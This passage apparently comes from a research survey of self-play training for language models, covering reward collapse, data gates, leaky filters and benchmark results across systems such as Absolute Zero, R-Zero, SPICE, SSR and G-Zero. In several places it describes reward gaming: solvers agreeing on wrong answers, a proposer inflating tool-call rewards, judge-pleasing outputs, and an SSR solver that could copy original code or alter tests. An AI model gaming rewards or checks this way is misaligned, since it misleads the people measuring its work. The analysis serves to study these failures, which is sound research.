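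Solvers trained with a self-consistency reward collapsed by agreeing on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward for agreement and the share of answers that were correct. With the gate off, this gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, so the answers almost always agreed and were almost always wrong. In the comparison run with the gate on, the gap stayed near zero.

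A solver cannot earn a grounded reward through agreement alone, but solvers trained with one failed too. Pu and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous programs, whose outputs depend on factors such as random ordering, how decimals are displayed or effects outside the program. For example, a Python program might put "ant", "bee" and "cat" into a set and then turn the set into a list. Sets have no fixed order, so the words can come out in a different order each time the program runs. Even a solver that understands the program perfectly has to guess the order, so its reward depends largely on luck.

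Random rewards better explain why the model failed to improve than why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01. The bad programs may have reinforced some habit that also ruined its answers to ordinary programs, but the reported measurements don't show one.

### When a grounded proposer speeds up collapse

In Python, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the run with a grounded proposer, which has access to real outputs, reached false agreement in fewer steps than the run with an ungrounded one. A grounded proposer might have been expected to protect the solver, and Pu and colleagues call this result the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

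A grounded proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, which give the solver the easiest path to full agreement. The proposer's access to the truth affects which questions the solver sees, but not how the solver's answers earn reward. If the solver settles on wrong answers, its reward does not correct them.

The explanation for this surprising result has problems. With the gate on, only programs that run reliably enter training, and the same combination of rewards led to an accuracy of 0.67, so clean programs alone cannot cause collapse. Pu and colleagues also write elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which seems to conflict with this explanation. In the small language, the solver with the grounded proposer finished with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The paradox depends mainly on the timing of two Python runs, so it is better evidence that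 a grounded proposer fails to prevent collapse than that it generally makes collapse faster.

### How much a leaky gate can admit

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested filters that let some invalid programs through. Every valid program passed, and each program that failed the check had a fixed chance of entering training. The solver learned from agreement, and the proposer's reward was ungrounded.

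When the filter let some failed programs through, the solver's reward became misleading well before its test accuracy fell much. With no leak, the average gap between the reward and the solver's true accuracy late in training was 0.16. With 5% of failed programs getting through, the gap was 0.44, yet accuracy at predicting outputs on the separate test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but 0.004 with a 40% leak.

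A broader average, which combined several kinds of test, hid the failure for even longer. At a 40% leak it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. Someone who watched only this average would probably conclude that training had done little, although the model had lost the skill it was practising.

The share of bad tasks in training depends on both the leak rate and how many proposals fail the check. If half of the proposals fail, a 5% leak makes about 5% of the admitted tasks bad, and a 40% leak makes 29% bad. If nine in ten fail, those shares are 31% and 78%. A system with a weaker proposer could therefore need a stricter gate, so 20% is not a safe limit for other systems.

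Bad tasks may also do more damage in self-play than in training on a fixed set. Pu and colleagues cite research on fixed questions in which a checker that gave up to 15% wrong labels still brought most of the benefit of a perfect one. In self-play, a bad task that enters the pool also influences what the proposer writes next, so errors can compound.

The group also tried loosening the filter after training had settled, keeping it strict for 150 steps and then admitting 5% of failed programs. The model did about as well as the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Yet admitting 5% from the start had barely reduced accuracy. Admitting failed programs later may do more harm, but the difference could also reflect variation between runs, which would make the exact thresholds less certain.

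### Running out of new tasks

A strict gate prevented collapse in these experiments, but it did not keep the model improving. With both rewards grounded, the Python solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving after about step 440. In the late stages of the leak experiment's strict run, only about 0.7% of proposals entered training.

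Loosening the gate with leaks of up to 20% left the share of admitted proposals almost unchanged. If programs that failed to run had been the main problem, a 20% leak would have let many more proposals in. Pu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty requirement caused the shortage of admitted tasks, because few proposals were both new and within the solver's reach.

Other systems have also levelled off. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, a 7B model's score slipped from 0.372 to 0.360 after the second iteration, while a 3B model gained about 2%. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images of the Earth, and it nearly stopped improving after six rounds on the same set of queries. Accuracy kept rising when the number of accumulated queries doubled with each new version. This suggests that new material helps, but the queries came from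 an existing dataset, so the experiment does not show that a proposer can supply it.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) links progress to the supply of newly verified tasks. A 4B model trained on its own problems, with answers computed by an interpreter, roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam as the range of verified tasks expanded. Results were less consistent in an earlier experiment in the same paper, where only one of four separate training lines met the success standard set beforehand and another had no rounds accepted after its first generation.

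The number of rounds before self-play plateaus varies widely. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a vision-language system's average accuracy was still rising in the fifth iteration, when it reached 56.6%.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes collapse in general to rounds that add no information the current model can learn. More precise rewards cannot make up for tasks that no longer contain such information. *OCNR* addresses this shortage by changing the proposer's reward to discourage new problems that a detector trained on past ones recognises. It reports less decline over repeated iterations, so the reward can still matter a good deal to long-term progress even where a gate keeps invalid tasks out.

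### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues argue that stability depends on the data gate, and that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable with any reward they tested. Their Python results are strong evidence that invalid tasks can ruin training even when the rewards come from real outputs, but the broader claim is harder to accept.

The gate depends on an outside check, the Python interpreter. Two of the gated solvers were rewarded for agreement alone, but the interpreter still determined which tasks they could practise on, and its checks stayed reliable no matter how much the model degraded. The experiment therefore compares using an interpreter before training with using one during grading. It does not show that a model can stay stable without outside help.

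The choice of reward also matters more in the small language. With the gate off, solvers with a grounded reward stayed close to their original accuracy, while those with a self-consistency reward fell well below it. Pu and colleagues argue that the language acts as its own gate because a valid expression cannot have an ambiguous output. That is reasonable, but the self-consistency solvers used the same language and still collapsed.

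One possible explanation is that some expressions have no answer, such as a division by zero. If a grounded reward gives every attempt at such a task zero, the solver learns nothing from it under GRPO. A self-consistency reward still favours the most common answer, so the solver learns to agree on an answer to an impossible question. If this explanation is correct, a grounded reward would provide some of the protection that a gate normally does.

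This also conflicts with the experiments on fixed questions, which suggest that valid questions are not always enough to prevent collapse. DAPO's problems come with known answers, so most of them would presumably pass any reasonable gate, but training with majority voting still collapsed on them.

Pu and colleagues may not have trained for long enough to see the same failure. Their solver received eight questions per step for at most 700 steps, or 5,600 questions including repeats. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step and saw accuracy begin to fall after about 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The comparison is inconclusive because the tasks and models differ, but the gate could have only delayed collapse. The shortage of new tasks may also have helped keep training stable, given how stable it was on very small sets of questions.

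The study covers one 4B model and seven of the eight possible combinations of rewards and gate. It leaves out a gated run with an ungrounded proposer and a grounded solver, though nothing in the other results suggests it would collapse. The final test in the small language has 150 questions, so chance could move a score near 0.53 up or down by about 0.08. The low scores of 0.38 and 0.18 are well outside that range, but the gains from training with the gate on are less certain.

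Training appears to need an outside check somewhere, and checking tasks before they enter training appears especially valuable when many of them may be invalid. Training on Python tasks still needed this check even with a grounded reward, and the evidence does not show that the check is enough without a grounded reward in long runs.

### Filtering without an interpreter

R-Zero also has a data gate, but it relies on the Solver's agreement with itself. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examines what this gate lets through by sampling 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds and having an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they were properly posed. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

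The filter made this worse. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. As the Solver improves, its answers to a clear question tend to agree, and the filter then rejects that question. If a question is missing a condition, the Solver's answers can keep disagreeing, so the question can still pass. R-Zero's filter therefore favours ambiguous tasks, which Python's gate removes.

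The same researchers also tested how much harm the invalid questions do. They trained on two sets of 1,273 questions that shared 766 valid ones. They left the remaining questions unchanged in one set and repaired them in the other. Results were similar at first, but the final mathematics average was 49.91 with the repaired set and 46.54 with the original. Bad questions therefore contribute to R-Zero's decline. A repair can change a question's clarity, its difficulty and the accuracy of its label, and the experiment does not show which of these mattered most.

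Without reliable answers, a collapse is also hard to notice while it is happening. Pu and colleagues could measure the gap between reward and accuracy because they had an interpreter. In a system that relies only on votes, agreement rises whether the model is learning or failing. Shafayat and colleagues found that labelled answers for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to choose a good stopping point for every test they used. This requires very little human data, but it can only preserve the model's best version and doesn't allow training to continue.

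Label errors do not always grow, at least over a few rounds. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that combines a small labelled set with selected unlabelled questions. Its pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds as it moved on to harder questions. The method starts from human-written questions and some known answers, so it does not solve the problem for a system that has neither.

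A model can sometimes check its own answers when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes little arithmetic. The model learned from its own judgments of its answers. Those judgments became less accurate after about 200 training steps, then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

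The checker still had to be reasonably capable. A 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. An instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. This approach suits puzzles with explicit rules much better than R-Zero's open-ended word problems, where judging whether a question has a single answer can be as hard as answering it.

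## Later systems that bring in tools, documents or a few human examples

A model that sets its own questions needs a steady supply of new ones and a reliable answer to each. Most of the systems that followed Absolute Zero and R-Zero get at least one of these from outside the model. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain why with a thought experiment in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A person who could learn only from the Python interpreter might master every detail of the language but would never discover what real software projects contain, because that knowledge does not follow from the rules of Python.

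The systems below range from those that add only a tool to one that adds human-written questions. Open-ended writing comes last because it needs a different kind of reward. Access to a tool or a document can raise a model's score without any training, so the most useful baseline is the same model with the same access but without the additional training.

### Tools that help the solver but do not check its answers

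*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of R-Zero's design but lets the solver pause its reasoning to run Python code, read the output and continue. The proposer earns a reward for questions that split the solver's answers, and a further reward for questions on which the solver runs code. A majority vote over ten answers still decides which answer counts as correct.

The interpreter makes the vote more reliable when the solver would otherwise make arithmetic mistakes, but it does not help when the solver has misunderstood the question. For the question about seating four people at a round table, a program that multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 returns 24 every time, so the interpreter could make this wrong answer more common. Xia and colleagues give less weight to questions with low agreement, where the label is least reliable, but this does not correct a mistake that most of the samples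 share.

| Mathematics average | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Untrained, with interpreter | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| R-Zero, no interpreter | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Agent0 | 52.5 | 58.2 |

Xia and colleagues describe the 8B result as an 18% improvement, a gain of 9 points from a starting score of 49.2. Giving the untrained model an interpreter adds 4 of those points. Training adds the other 5, slightly less than the 5.5 points that R-Zero adds without a tool. For the 4B model, the interpreter alone adds only 1.6 points and training adds 8.3, compared with 6.5 for R-Zero. Agent0's lead over R-Zero therefore includes both any improvement in the training and the benefit of using an interpreter during the test.

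The tests of Agent0's separate parts are hard to interpret. The 8B system scored lower than the model had before any training when the proposer was left untrained (46.8), when the reward for tool use was removed (48.7) and when the repetition penalty was removed (47.9). R-Zero still improved in its own tests without a trained proposer or a repetition penalty. Either these parts prevent a collapse in Agent0 or the runs differed in some other way, and Xia and colleagues do not say which.

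The paper also reports that the solver's average number of tool calls per question rose from 1.65 to 2.60 over three iterations, and presents this as proof that the tasks came to depend more on tools. But the proposer's reward is higher when the solver makes more tool calls, so the increase shows that the proposer learned to prompt these calls, but not whether the questions needed them.

*MM-Zero* uses a drawing tool and three copies of a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. The Proposer describes a picture and writes two questions about it, an easy one with an answer and a hard one without. The Coder writes a drawing program, which ordinary software turns into an image, and the Solver answers both questions. If the description calls for a chart with five bars, the easy question might ask how many bars there are. A wrong answer suggests that the image does not match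 the description, so the system keeps an image for the Solver's training only if the Solver gets the easy question right more than half the time.

A majority vote decides whether the Solver has read the image correctly, since running the drawing program proves only that an image exists. Tempo-Zero avoids this weakness by taking its answers from the record of the program that made the video.

MM-Zero's 8B model improved its average over ten benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.0 after one iteration and 53.1 after two. The 4B model also made almost all of its gain in the first iteration. The paper lists this model's starting average as 50.2, but the ten scores beside that figure average 49.3. On recalculated averages, the model rose from 49.3 to 53.0 after one iteration and was still at 53.0 after three. Both models had learned to follow instructions before this training began.

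### A search engine that supplies facts

*Dr. Zero* describes a system in which the proposer and the solver can both search the English Wikipedia. The proposer looks things up, writes a question and supplies an answer that the retrieved passages are supposed to support. Questions take one to four steps to answer. For example, finding where a novelist was born takes one step, and finding the river that runs through that town takes another. The solver runs its own searches and earns a reward if its answer matches the proposer's.

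No program checks that the passages support the proposer's answer. The designers rely partly on the difficulty reward to discourage wrong answers. This reward is highest when exactly one of the solver's five attempts succeeds and zero when all five fail, so the proposer receives none for a wrong answer that the solver never reproduces. The designers acknowledge that this reduces wrong and ambiguous answers but does not eliminate them.

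Searching makes each attempt slow, so Dr. Zero also changes how it trains the proposer. With ordinary GRPO, it would write four candidate questions from one prompt and collect four answers to each, for a total of 20 runs. Instead, it writes one question and collects five answers, for a total of six runs. It then compares the question's reward with those of other questions that need the same number of steps.

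| Share of answers that exactly match, average of seven tests | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 0.134 | 0.181 |
| Untrained, with retrieved passages | 0.270 | 0.304 |
| R-Zero with search added | 0.256 | – |
| Dr. Zero | 0.326 | 0.372 |
| Search-R1, trained on human questions | 0.327 | 0.384 |

Most of the improvement over the plain model comes from access to Wikipedia. Training adds 0.056 for the 3B model and 0.068 for the 7B model over the untrained model with retrieved passages. R-Zero with search does slightly worse than that untrained model, which suggests that search does little for a self-play system if its proposer has not learned to write questions that require it.

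The near tie with Search-R1 is more impressive because Search-R1 learned from questions and answers that people had collected. Dr. Zero does better on all three tests of one-step questions at both sizes, while Search-R1 does better on all four multi-step tests at 3B and on three of them at 7B. The comparison is somewhat generous to Dr. Zero because its 7B score comes from the best of three iterations, and its proposer wrote training questions from the same copy of Wikipedia that the solver searched during the tests. Dr. Zero's designers also note that their tests cannot distinguish better reasoning from better searching.

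### Documents that only the proposer reads

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed collection of 20,000 documents, some mathematical and some general. One model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. As solver, it sees only the question. The questions are multiple choice with four options or open questions with a short answer, so a program can compare the solver's answer with the proposer's.

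The proposer and solver share the same parameters, but the passage gives the proposer information that the solver lacks. In R-Zero, neither role has an information advantage, because the questions and labels both come from what the model already knows.

Printed examples show how the questions develop. Early in training, the proposer reads a passage about the size of the solar system and asks for the diameter of the Moon, which the solver has to recall. By step 480, the proposer uses the same passage to invent a planet whose moon, 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away, exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun (1,391,000 km). The solver must find the distance to the star. The distances have the same ratio as the diameters, so the answer is 374,000 × 1,391,000 ÷ 3,475, or about 149.7 million km.

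The proposer's answer is 149.6 million km, which the passage gives as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This is the closest of the four options, so the label is correct. But the passage confirms only the figure. Whether the figure answers the question depends on the proposer's reasoning, which nothing in the system checks. A document is therefore a weaker check than an interpreter, especially when the questions go beyond what the text states.

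Liu and colleagues trained four base models and ran the competing methods themselves from public code. They also tried using a fixed 32B model to write the questions.

| Average of 11 benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
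| Questions from a fixed 32B model | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE ranks first on all four models, which is better evidence than a win on one. Using a larger model to write the questions helped Qwen3-4B a good deal but did worse than R-Zero and Absolute Zero on two of the other three models, so SPICE's lead probably does not depend on a more capable question writer.

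SPICE's gain depends partly on how researchers measured the starting point. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Liu and colleagues score the untrained 4B model at 72.6, while Xia and colleagues score it at 87.8. Using the higher score would reduce SPICE's 9.1-point gain by about 1.4 points but would not affect its lead over R-Zero.

Liu and colleagues also trained the 4B model without documents to measure what the documents contribute. It scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 for a run with documents and 35.8 for the untrained model, so about 60% of the gain remained. Removing the documents removes both the material for new questions and the source of the answers, and the experiment cannot show which loss matters more. Training on questions written from documents but labelled by majority vote would help to separate the two effects.

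The subject of the documents clearly affected the 4B model's scores. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 on mathematics and 37.0 on general reasoning. With only mathematical documents, the averages were 53.4 and 29.8, and with the full mixture they were 50.6 and 35.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture is best overall, with 44.9 against 43.2 for mathematical documents alone. However, seven of the 11 benchmarks test mathematics, and weighting the two averages by the number of benchmarks gives 44.8 for the mathematical documents, so the two are nearly equal overall but have different strengths.

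*LongZero* deals with training on long texts, where the origin of the text also matters. A long document that people wrote can contain facts new to the model, while one the model wrote mostly rearranges what it has already learned.

### Software projects that come with tests

Self-play SWE-RL, or SSR, is the system behind the thought experiment about Python. It starts from real software projects, each in a sandbox with everything needed to run the code. A 32B model acts as both bug injector and solver. As injector, it explores a project, works out how to run the tests, breaks something, and then weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it receives the broken project and the missing part of the tests, and must repair the code so that all the relevant tests pass.

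The data gate checks each bug with a series of test runs. Enough tests must pass in the original project, some of them must fail once the bug is in place, and the weakened tests must hide some of those failures. The system also restores each changed file individually and rejects the bug unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This filters out bugs that include changes unrelated to the fault.

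To stop the solver from cheating, the system also deletes the project's version history, because the solver could copy the original code from it. Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files in case the solver has changed them.

A failed repair can become a new task, since the solver often introduces another mistake while trying to fix the first one. Wei and colleagues argue that these bugs resemble the ones programmers make by accident. They turn failed repairs into tasks for only one round, because later rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

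SSR improved the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real programming problems. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same projects with problem descriptions, tests and test commands that people had written or selected. SSR scored higher throughout training. The benchmarks describe their problems in ordinary language, which SSR's training tasks never do, so the improvement carried over to problems presented in a different form.

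What the projects contain seems to matter more than a finely adjusted difficulty reward. When the instructions only asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and also letting it undo past changes recorded in the project's history worked best. Rewarding the bug injector only for valid bugs, regardless of how often the solver could fix them, made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the injector to learn much from.

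SSR doesn't need bug reports, but it still depends heavily on human work. People wrote the projects, their histories and the test files used to check whether a repair is correct. The model only has to find the tests and learn to run them.

A related release by spade-rl describes a model that writes executable environments and then learns to solve them. The release also includes collections of text for grounding, so the approach combines checking by execution with outside text.

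### A few thousand human examples

Yu and colleagues built R-Few to keep R-Zero's questions from growing longer and more alike. It brings back a small number of human questions and answers, taken from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions collected from the web. One version uses 1% of the set, or about 2,300 questions, and another uses 5%, or about 11,600.

For each question, the proposer's prompt includes between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random. With zero examples, the proposer works just as R-Zero's Challenger does, so the system can still produce questions unlike anything in the human set. The base model had trouble following the longer prompts, so the researchers added a short stage of supervised fine-tuning to teach it the format.

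The solver trains on human and self-written questions together. It attempts each question several times, and the system keeps the questions it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. For self-written questions, an answer still counts as right if it matches the majority answer. The researchers count the human examples double in the reward to help keep the solver from forgetting them.

Yu and colleagues compare R-Few with General-Reasoner, a model trained on all of WebInstruct. They ran R-Zero themselves and took SPICE's scores from Liu and colleagues.

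| Method | Outside material | 4B average | 8B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |

For the 4B model, R-Zero achieves 51% of General-Reasoner's gain with no human questions. R-Few achieves 65% with 1% of the questions and 71% with 5%. For the 8B model, the shares are 62%, 85% and 111%. The larger model apparently needs fewer examples, but its lead over General-Reasoner depends on the AMC competition problems, where R-Few scores 72.3 and General-Reasoner scores 64.8. Without that benchmark, R-Few averages 54.8 and General-Reasoner averages 54.9.

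Yu and colleagues present these results as evidence that a little human guidance makes self-play much more effective, but much of the gain may come from the solver practising on the human questions. Training the solver on the same 11,600 questions without a proposer would show how much the self-written questions add. Their comparisons do not include this run, and General-Reasoner is not a substitute because it used 20 times as many questions.

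The choice of examples also affects which subjects the model improves in. When the researchers took human questions from only one subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics questions helped across the widest range of subjects, especially in physics. A developer could therefore choose examples to guide what a system gets better at, which is difficult when the proposer works from one general prompt.

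### Writing that has no single right answer

All of these systems need an answer that a program can compare or test. Letters, stories and advice have no such answer, and two good versions may have hardly a sentence in common. Another language model can score the responses instead, but *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises two problems with this: the judge's ability limits what the model can learn, and the model may learn to write long responses or use a certain layout because the judge scores them higher.

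G-Zero replaces the judge with a hint. The proposer writes a request along with a hint about how to answer it. The solver, which the paper calls the Generator, writes one response without the hint and one with it. Training then makes the hinted response more likely and the unhinted one less likely, even when no hint is present. The aim is for the model to respond as well without a hint as it does with one.

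The proposer's reward, called Hint-δ, measures how much the hint changes the solver's view of its own unhinted response:

δ = average over the words of the unhinted response [ log P(word without the hint) − log P(word with the hint) ]

δ is zero if the hint doesn't change any word's probability, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it halves each word's probability. Huang and colleagues reason that δ will be large only when the request is hard for the solver and the hint contains information the solver lacks.

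But δ measures change, which is not always improvement. If the request is for a letter of condolence, a hint to include a fond memory of the person would probably improve the letter. A hint to write in rhyming couplets could change the wording even more, but would probably make the letter worse. G-Zero would treat the hinted letter as better in both cases.

Several rules limit how far the proposer can exploit δ. The proposer loses 0.03 of reward for every 100 characters in a hint beyond the first 200. It also loses reward for requests that resemble others in the batch, much as in R-Zero. Because δ is averaged over words, the proposer can't raise it simply by asking for long responses. In a sample of 1,824 responses, longer ones tended to have a lower δ.

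The researchers discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ before training the solver. They argue that the solver learns finer distinctions from small differences and that very large ones can make training unstable. This filter would probably remove many hints like the one about couplets, but it always keeps half of the pairs, even if most of the hints in a round are bad.

Huang and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible policy. The proof assumes that the requests are varied and that the hinted response is actually worse in only a few pairs. The second assumption, that most hints help, is the main point in doubt.

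G-Zero reports gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME. The AIME has 30 questions, so the second gain amounts to between one and two more correct answers. G-Zero trains without a judge, but its measured success on open-ended requests still depends on one, because AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare responses.

Bailey and colleagues used a model called the Guide to judge practice theorems. They combined its score with a reward that depends on checked proofs, which limited how much the Guide could be exploited. Open-ended writing has no equivalent of the proof checker, so a judge's mistakes would pass directly into the reward.

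### What "zero data" means for each system

The papers on Agent0, MM-Zero and G-Zero all have "zero data" in their titles, and the subtitle of *Dr. Zero* refers to search agents "without training data". For some of these systems, these phrases are accurate only if "data" means questions and answers.

| System | Who writes the task | What decides the answer | Is "zero data" accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
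| Agent0 | proposer | majority vote, with an interpreter to help | Yes; the outside addition is a tool |
| MM-Zero | Proposer, with a Coder to draw the image | majority vote on the hard question | Yes, including images |
| G-Zero | proposer, with a hint | the assumption that a hint improves the response | Yes, for requests and responses |
| Dr. Zero | proposer with a search engine | the proposer's answer, based on retrieved passages | Only for questions and answers; Wikipedia supplies facts |
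| SPICE | proposer with a document | an answer taken from the document | Only for questions and answers; it uses 20,000 documents |
| SSR | model that inserts bugs | the project's own tests | Only for bug reports; code and tests come from people |
| R-Few | proposer with up to five examples | majority vote, or the dataset's answer for human questions | No; it uses thousands of human questions and answers |

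### How much outside material is enough

R-Few provides the clearest comparison of different amounts of human data, with the first few thousand examples producing the largest gains per example. The first 2,300 questions raised the 4B model's average by 1.7 points and the 8B model's by 1.4. The next 9,300 added 0.8 and 1.6 points. This suggests that a small amount of human data can be enough to improve on R-Zero. However, the 4B model still scored 3.6 points below General-Reasoner, which used the full dataset.

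These differences are close in size to the variation between laboratories. On the nine benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, the 4B model averaged 48.2 after their own R-Zero run, while the run by Liu and colleagues works out at 46.6. This 1.6-point gap is almost as large as the apparent effect of the first 2,300 examples. SPICE beats R-Zero by 3.2 or 4.8 points, depending on which run is the baseline, so the benefit of documents is somewhat better established for this model.

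Absolute Zero's trial with LeetCode exercises suggests that outside material does not always help. The early lead in coding disappeared and mathematics scores ended up lower, possibly because the exercises were too narrow. Similarly, SPICE's 4B model scored 6.2 points lower on mathematics with general documents alone than with the mixture.

The timing of outside material may matter as well. The LeetCode programs were added only at the start, and their share of the collection shrank as the model added valid tasks. SPICE, in contrast, gives the proposer a passage for every question, and R-Few usually gives it new examples. A steady supply could help more than a larger set supplied once, though none of these experiments varied the timing while keeping the amount fixed.

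How much outside material a system needs also depends on how it uses that material. In SSR, the project's tests determine whether each answer is correct, and self-written tasks outperformed human ones on the same projects. In R-Few, a majority vote sets most labels, so the human examples can make the questions clearer and more varied but cannot correct a mistake that the solver makes consistently. More examples of the same kind would not remove that limit unless human questions replaced most of the self-written ones.

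## Measured gains on benchmarks

The largest overall gain in the two founding papers' main results is 13.2 points, for a 14B model trained with Absolute Zero, which is too large to attribute to chance. It is less clear whether self-written questions are as good as human-written ones, and how much of the improvement comes from starting scores that understate what the models could already do.

### Absolute Zero against models trained on curated questions

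Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments on two 7B Qwen2.5 models, the general base model and the coder model. They tested them on three coding benchmarks (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench) and six mathematics benchmarks (the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 2023 AMC, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench). Each model answered each question once by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This makes a trained model's score reproducible, but it does not show how much the score would change if training were repeated.

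The table groups models by their starting point. SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and AceCoder-Rule use ordinary reinforcement learning on curated questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the developer's general-purpose version of the base model.

| Model | Curated examples | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting from Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Untrained | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
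| Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | about 1.15 million | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| **Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder** | | | | |
| Untrained | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The paper's main claim rests on the coder model's score of 50.4, which is 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best of the models trained on curated data. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from a different base model, and when Absolute Zero starts from that same base, it scores 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. Much of the coder model's lead therefore comes from the choice of base model.

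The comparison between the coder model and Open-Reasoner-Zero also depends on how the average is calculated. Coding makes up half of the overall score but only three of the nine tests. If all nine tests count equally, the coder model scores 46.6 and Open-Reasoner-Zero 46.3.

The coder model scores 39.1 in mathematics alone, below three models trained on mathematics questions: Open-Reasoner-Zero (41.6), Oat-Zero (44.3) and PRIME-Zero (45.8). Oat-Zero and PRIME-Zero are much weaker at coding, averaging 45.5 and 37.2. Absolute Zero's strength is improving both subjects at once.

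Absolute Zero's coder model averages 61.6 on the coding benchmarks, 0.3 points above CodeR1-12k, which learned from 12,000 curated programming problems. Absolute Zero does better on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, while CodeR1-12k is 3.9 points ahead on MBPP+. Most of Absolute Zero's own coding gain comes from LiveCodeBench, where its score rises from 19.9 to 31.7. Its MBPP+ score rises by only 0.3 points, or one problem.

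The best evidence for Absolute Zero is how much its training on code improves its mathematics. Starting from the coder model, it gained 15.2 points in mathematics, while two models trained on curated coding data from the same start gained 3.6 and 4.6. Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of only 0.65 points across six such models, but that comparison is a little unfair because the other four started from instruction-tuned models that already scored about 37. Zhao and colleagues also say they trained Absolute Zero for more steps than is typical for this kind of model, which may account for part of the difference.

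The general base model scored 46.8 after training, almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 46.7. This is a notable result for a method with no question set, since the instruct model learned from more than a million examples. However, the instruct model also has to handle conversation and many other requests that these nine tests do not measure. The base model's HumanEval+ score fell slightly during training, from 73.2 to 71.3, a drop of three problems out of 164.

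### Whether larger models gain more

Zhao and colleagues also trained 3B and 14B coder models and Llama-3.1-8B, which is from a different model family. The gains below are differences between the reported scores. Some of the gains printed in the paper are slightly different. For example, the paper gives 13.5 instead of 13.2 for the 14B model.

| Model | Coding gain | Mathematics gain | Overall before | Overall after | Overall gain |
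|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 3.7 | 7.7 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 5.0 | 15.2 | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 3.6 | 22.8 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1 | 3.4 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Larger models gained more overall, and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that still larger models would benefit even more. On tests of predicting a program's input or output, which resemble the training tasks, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving.

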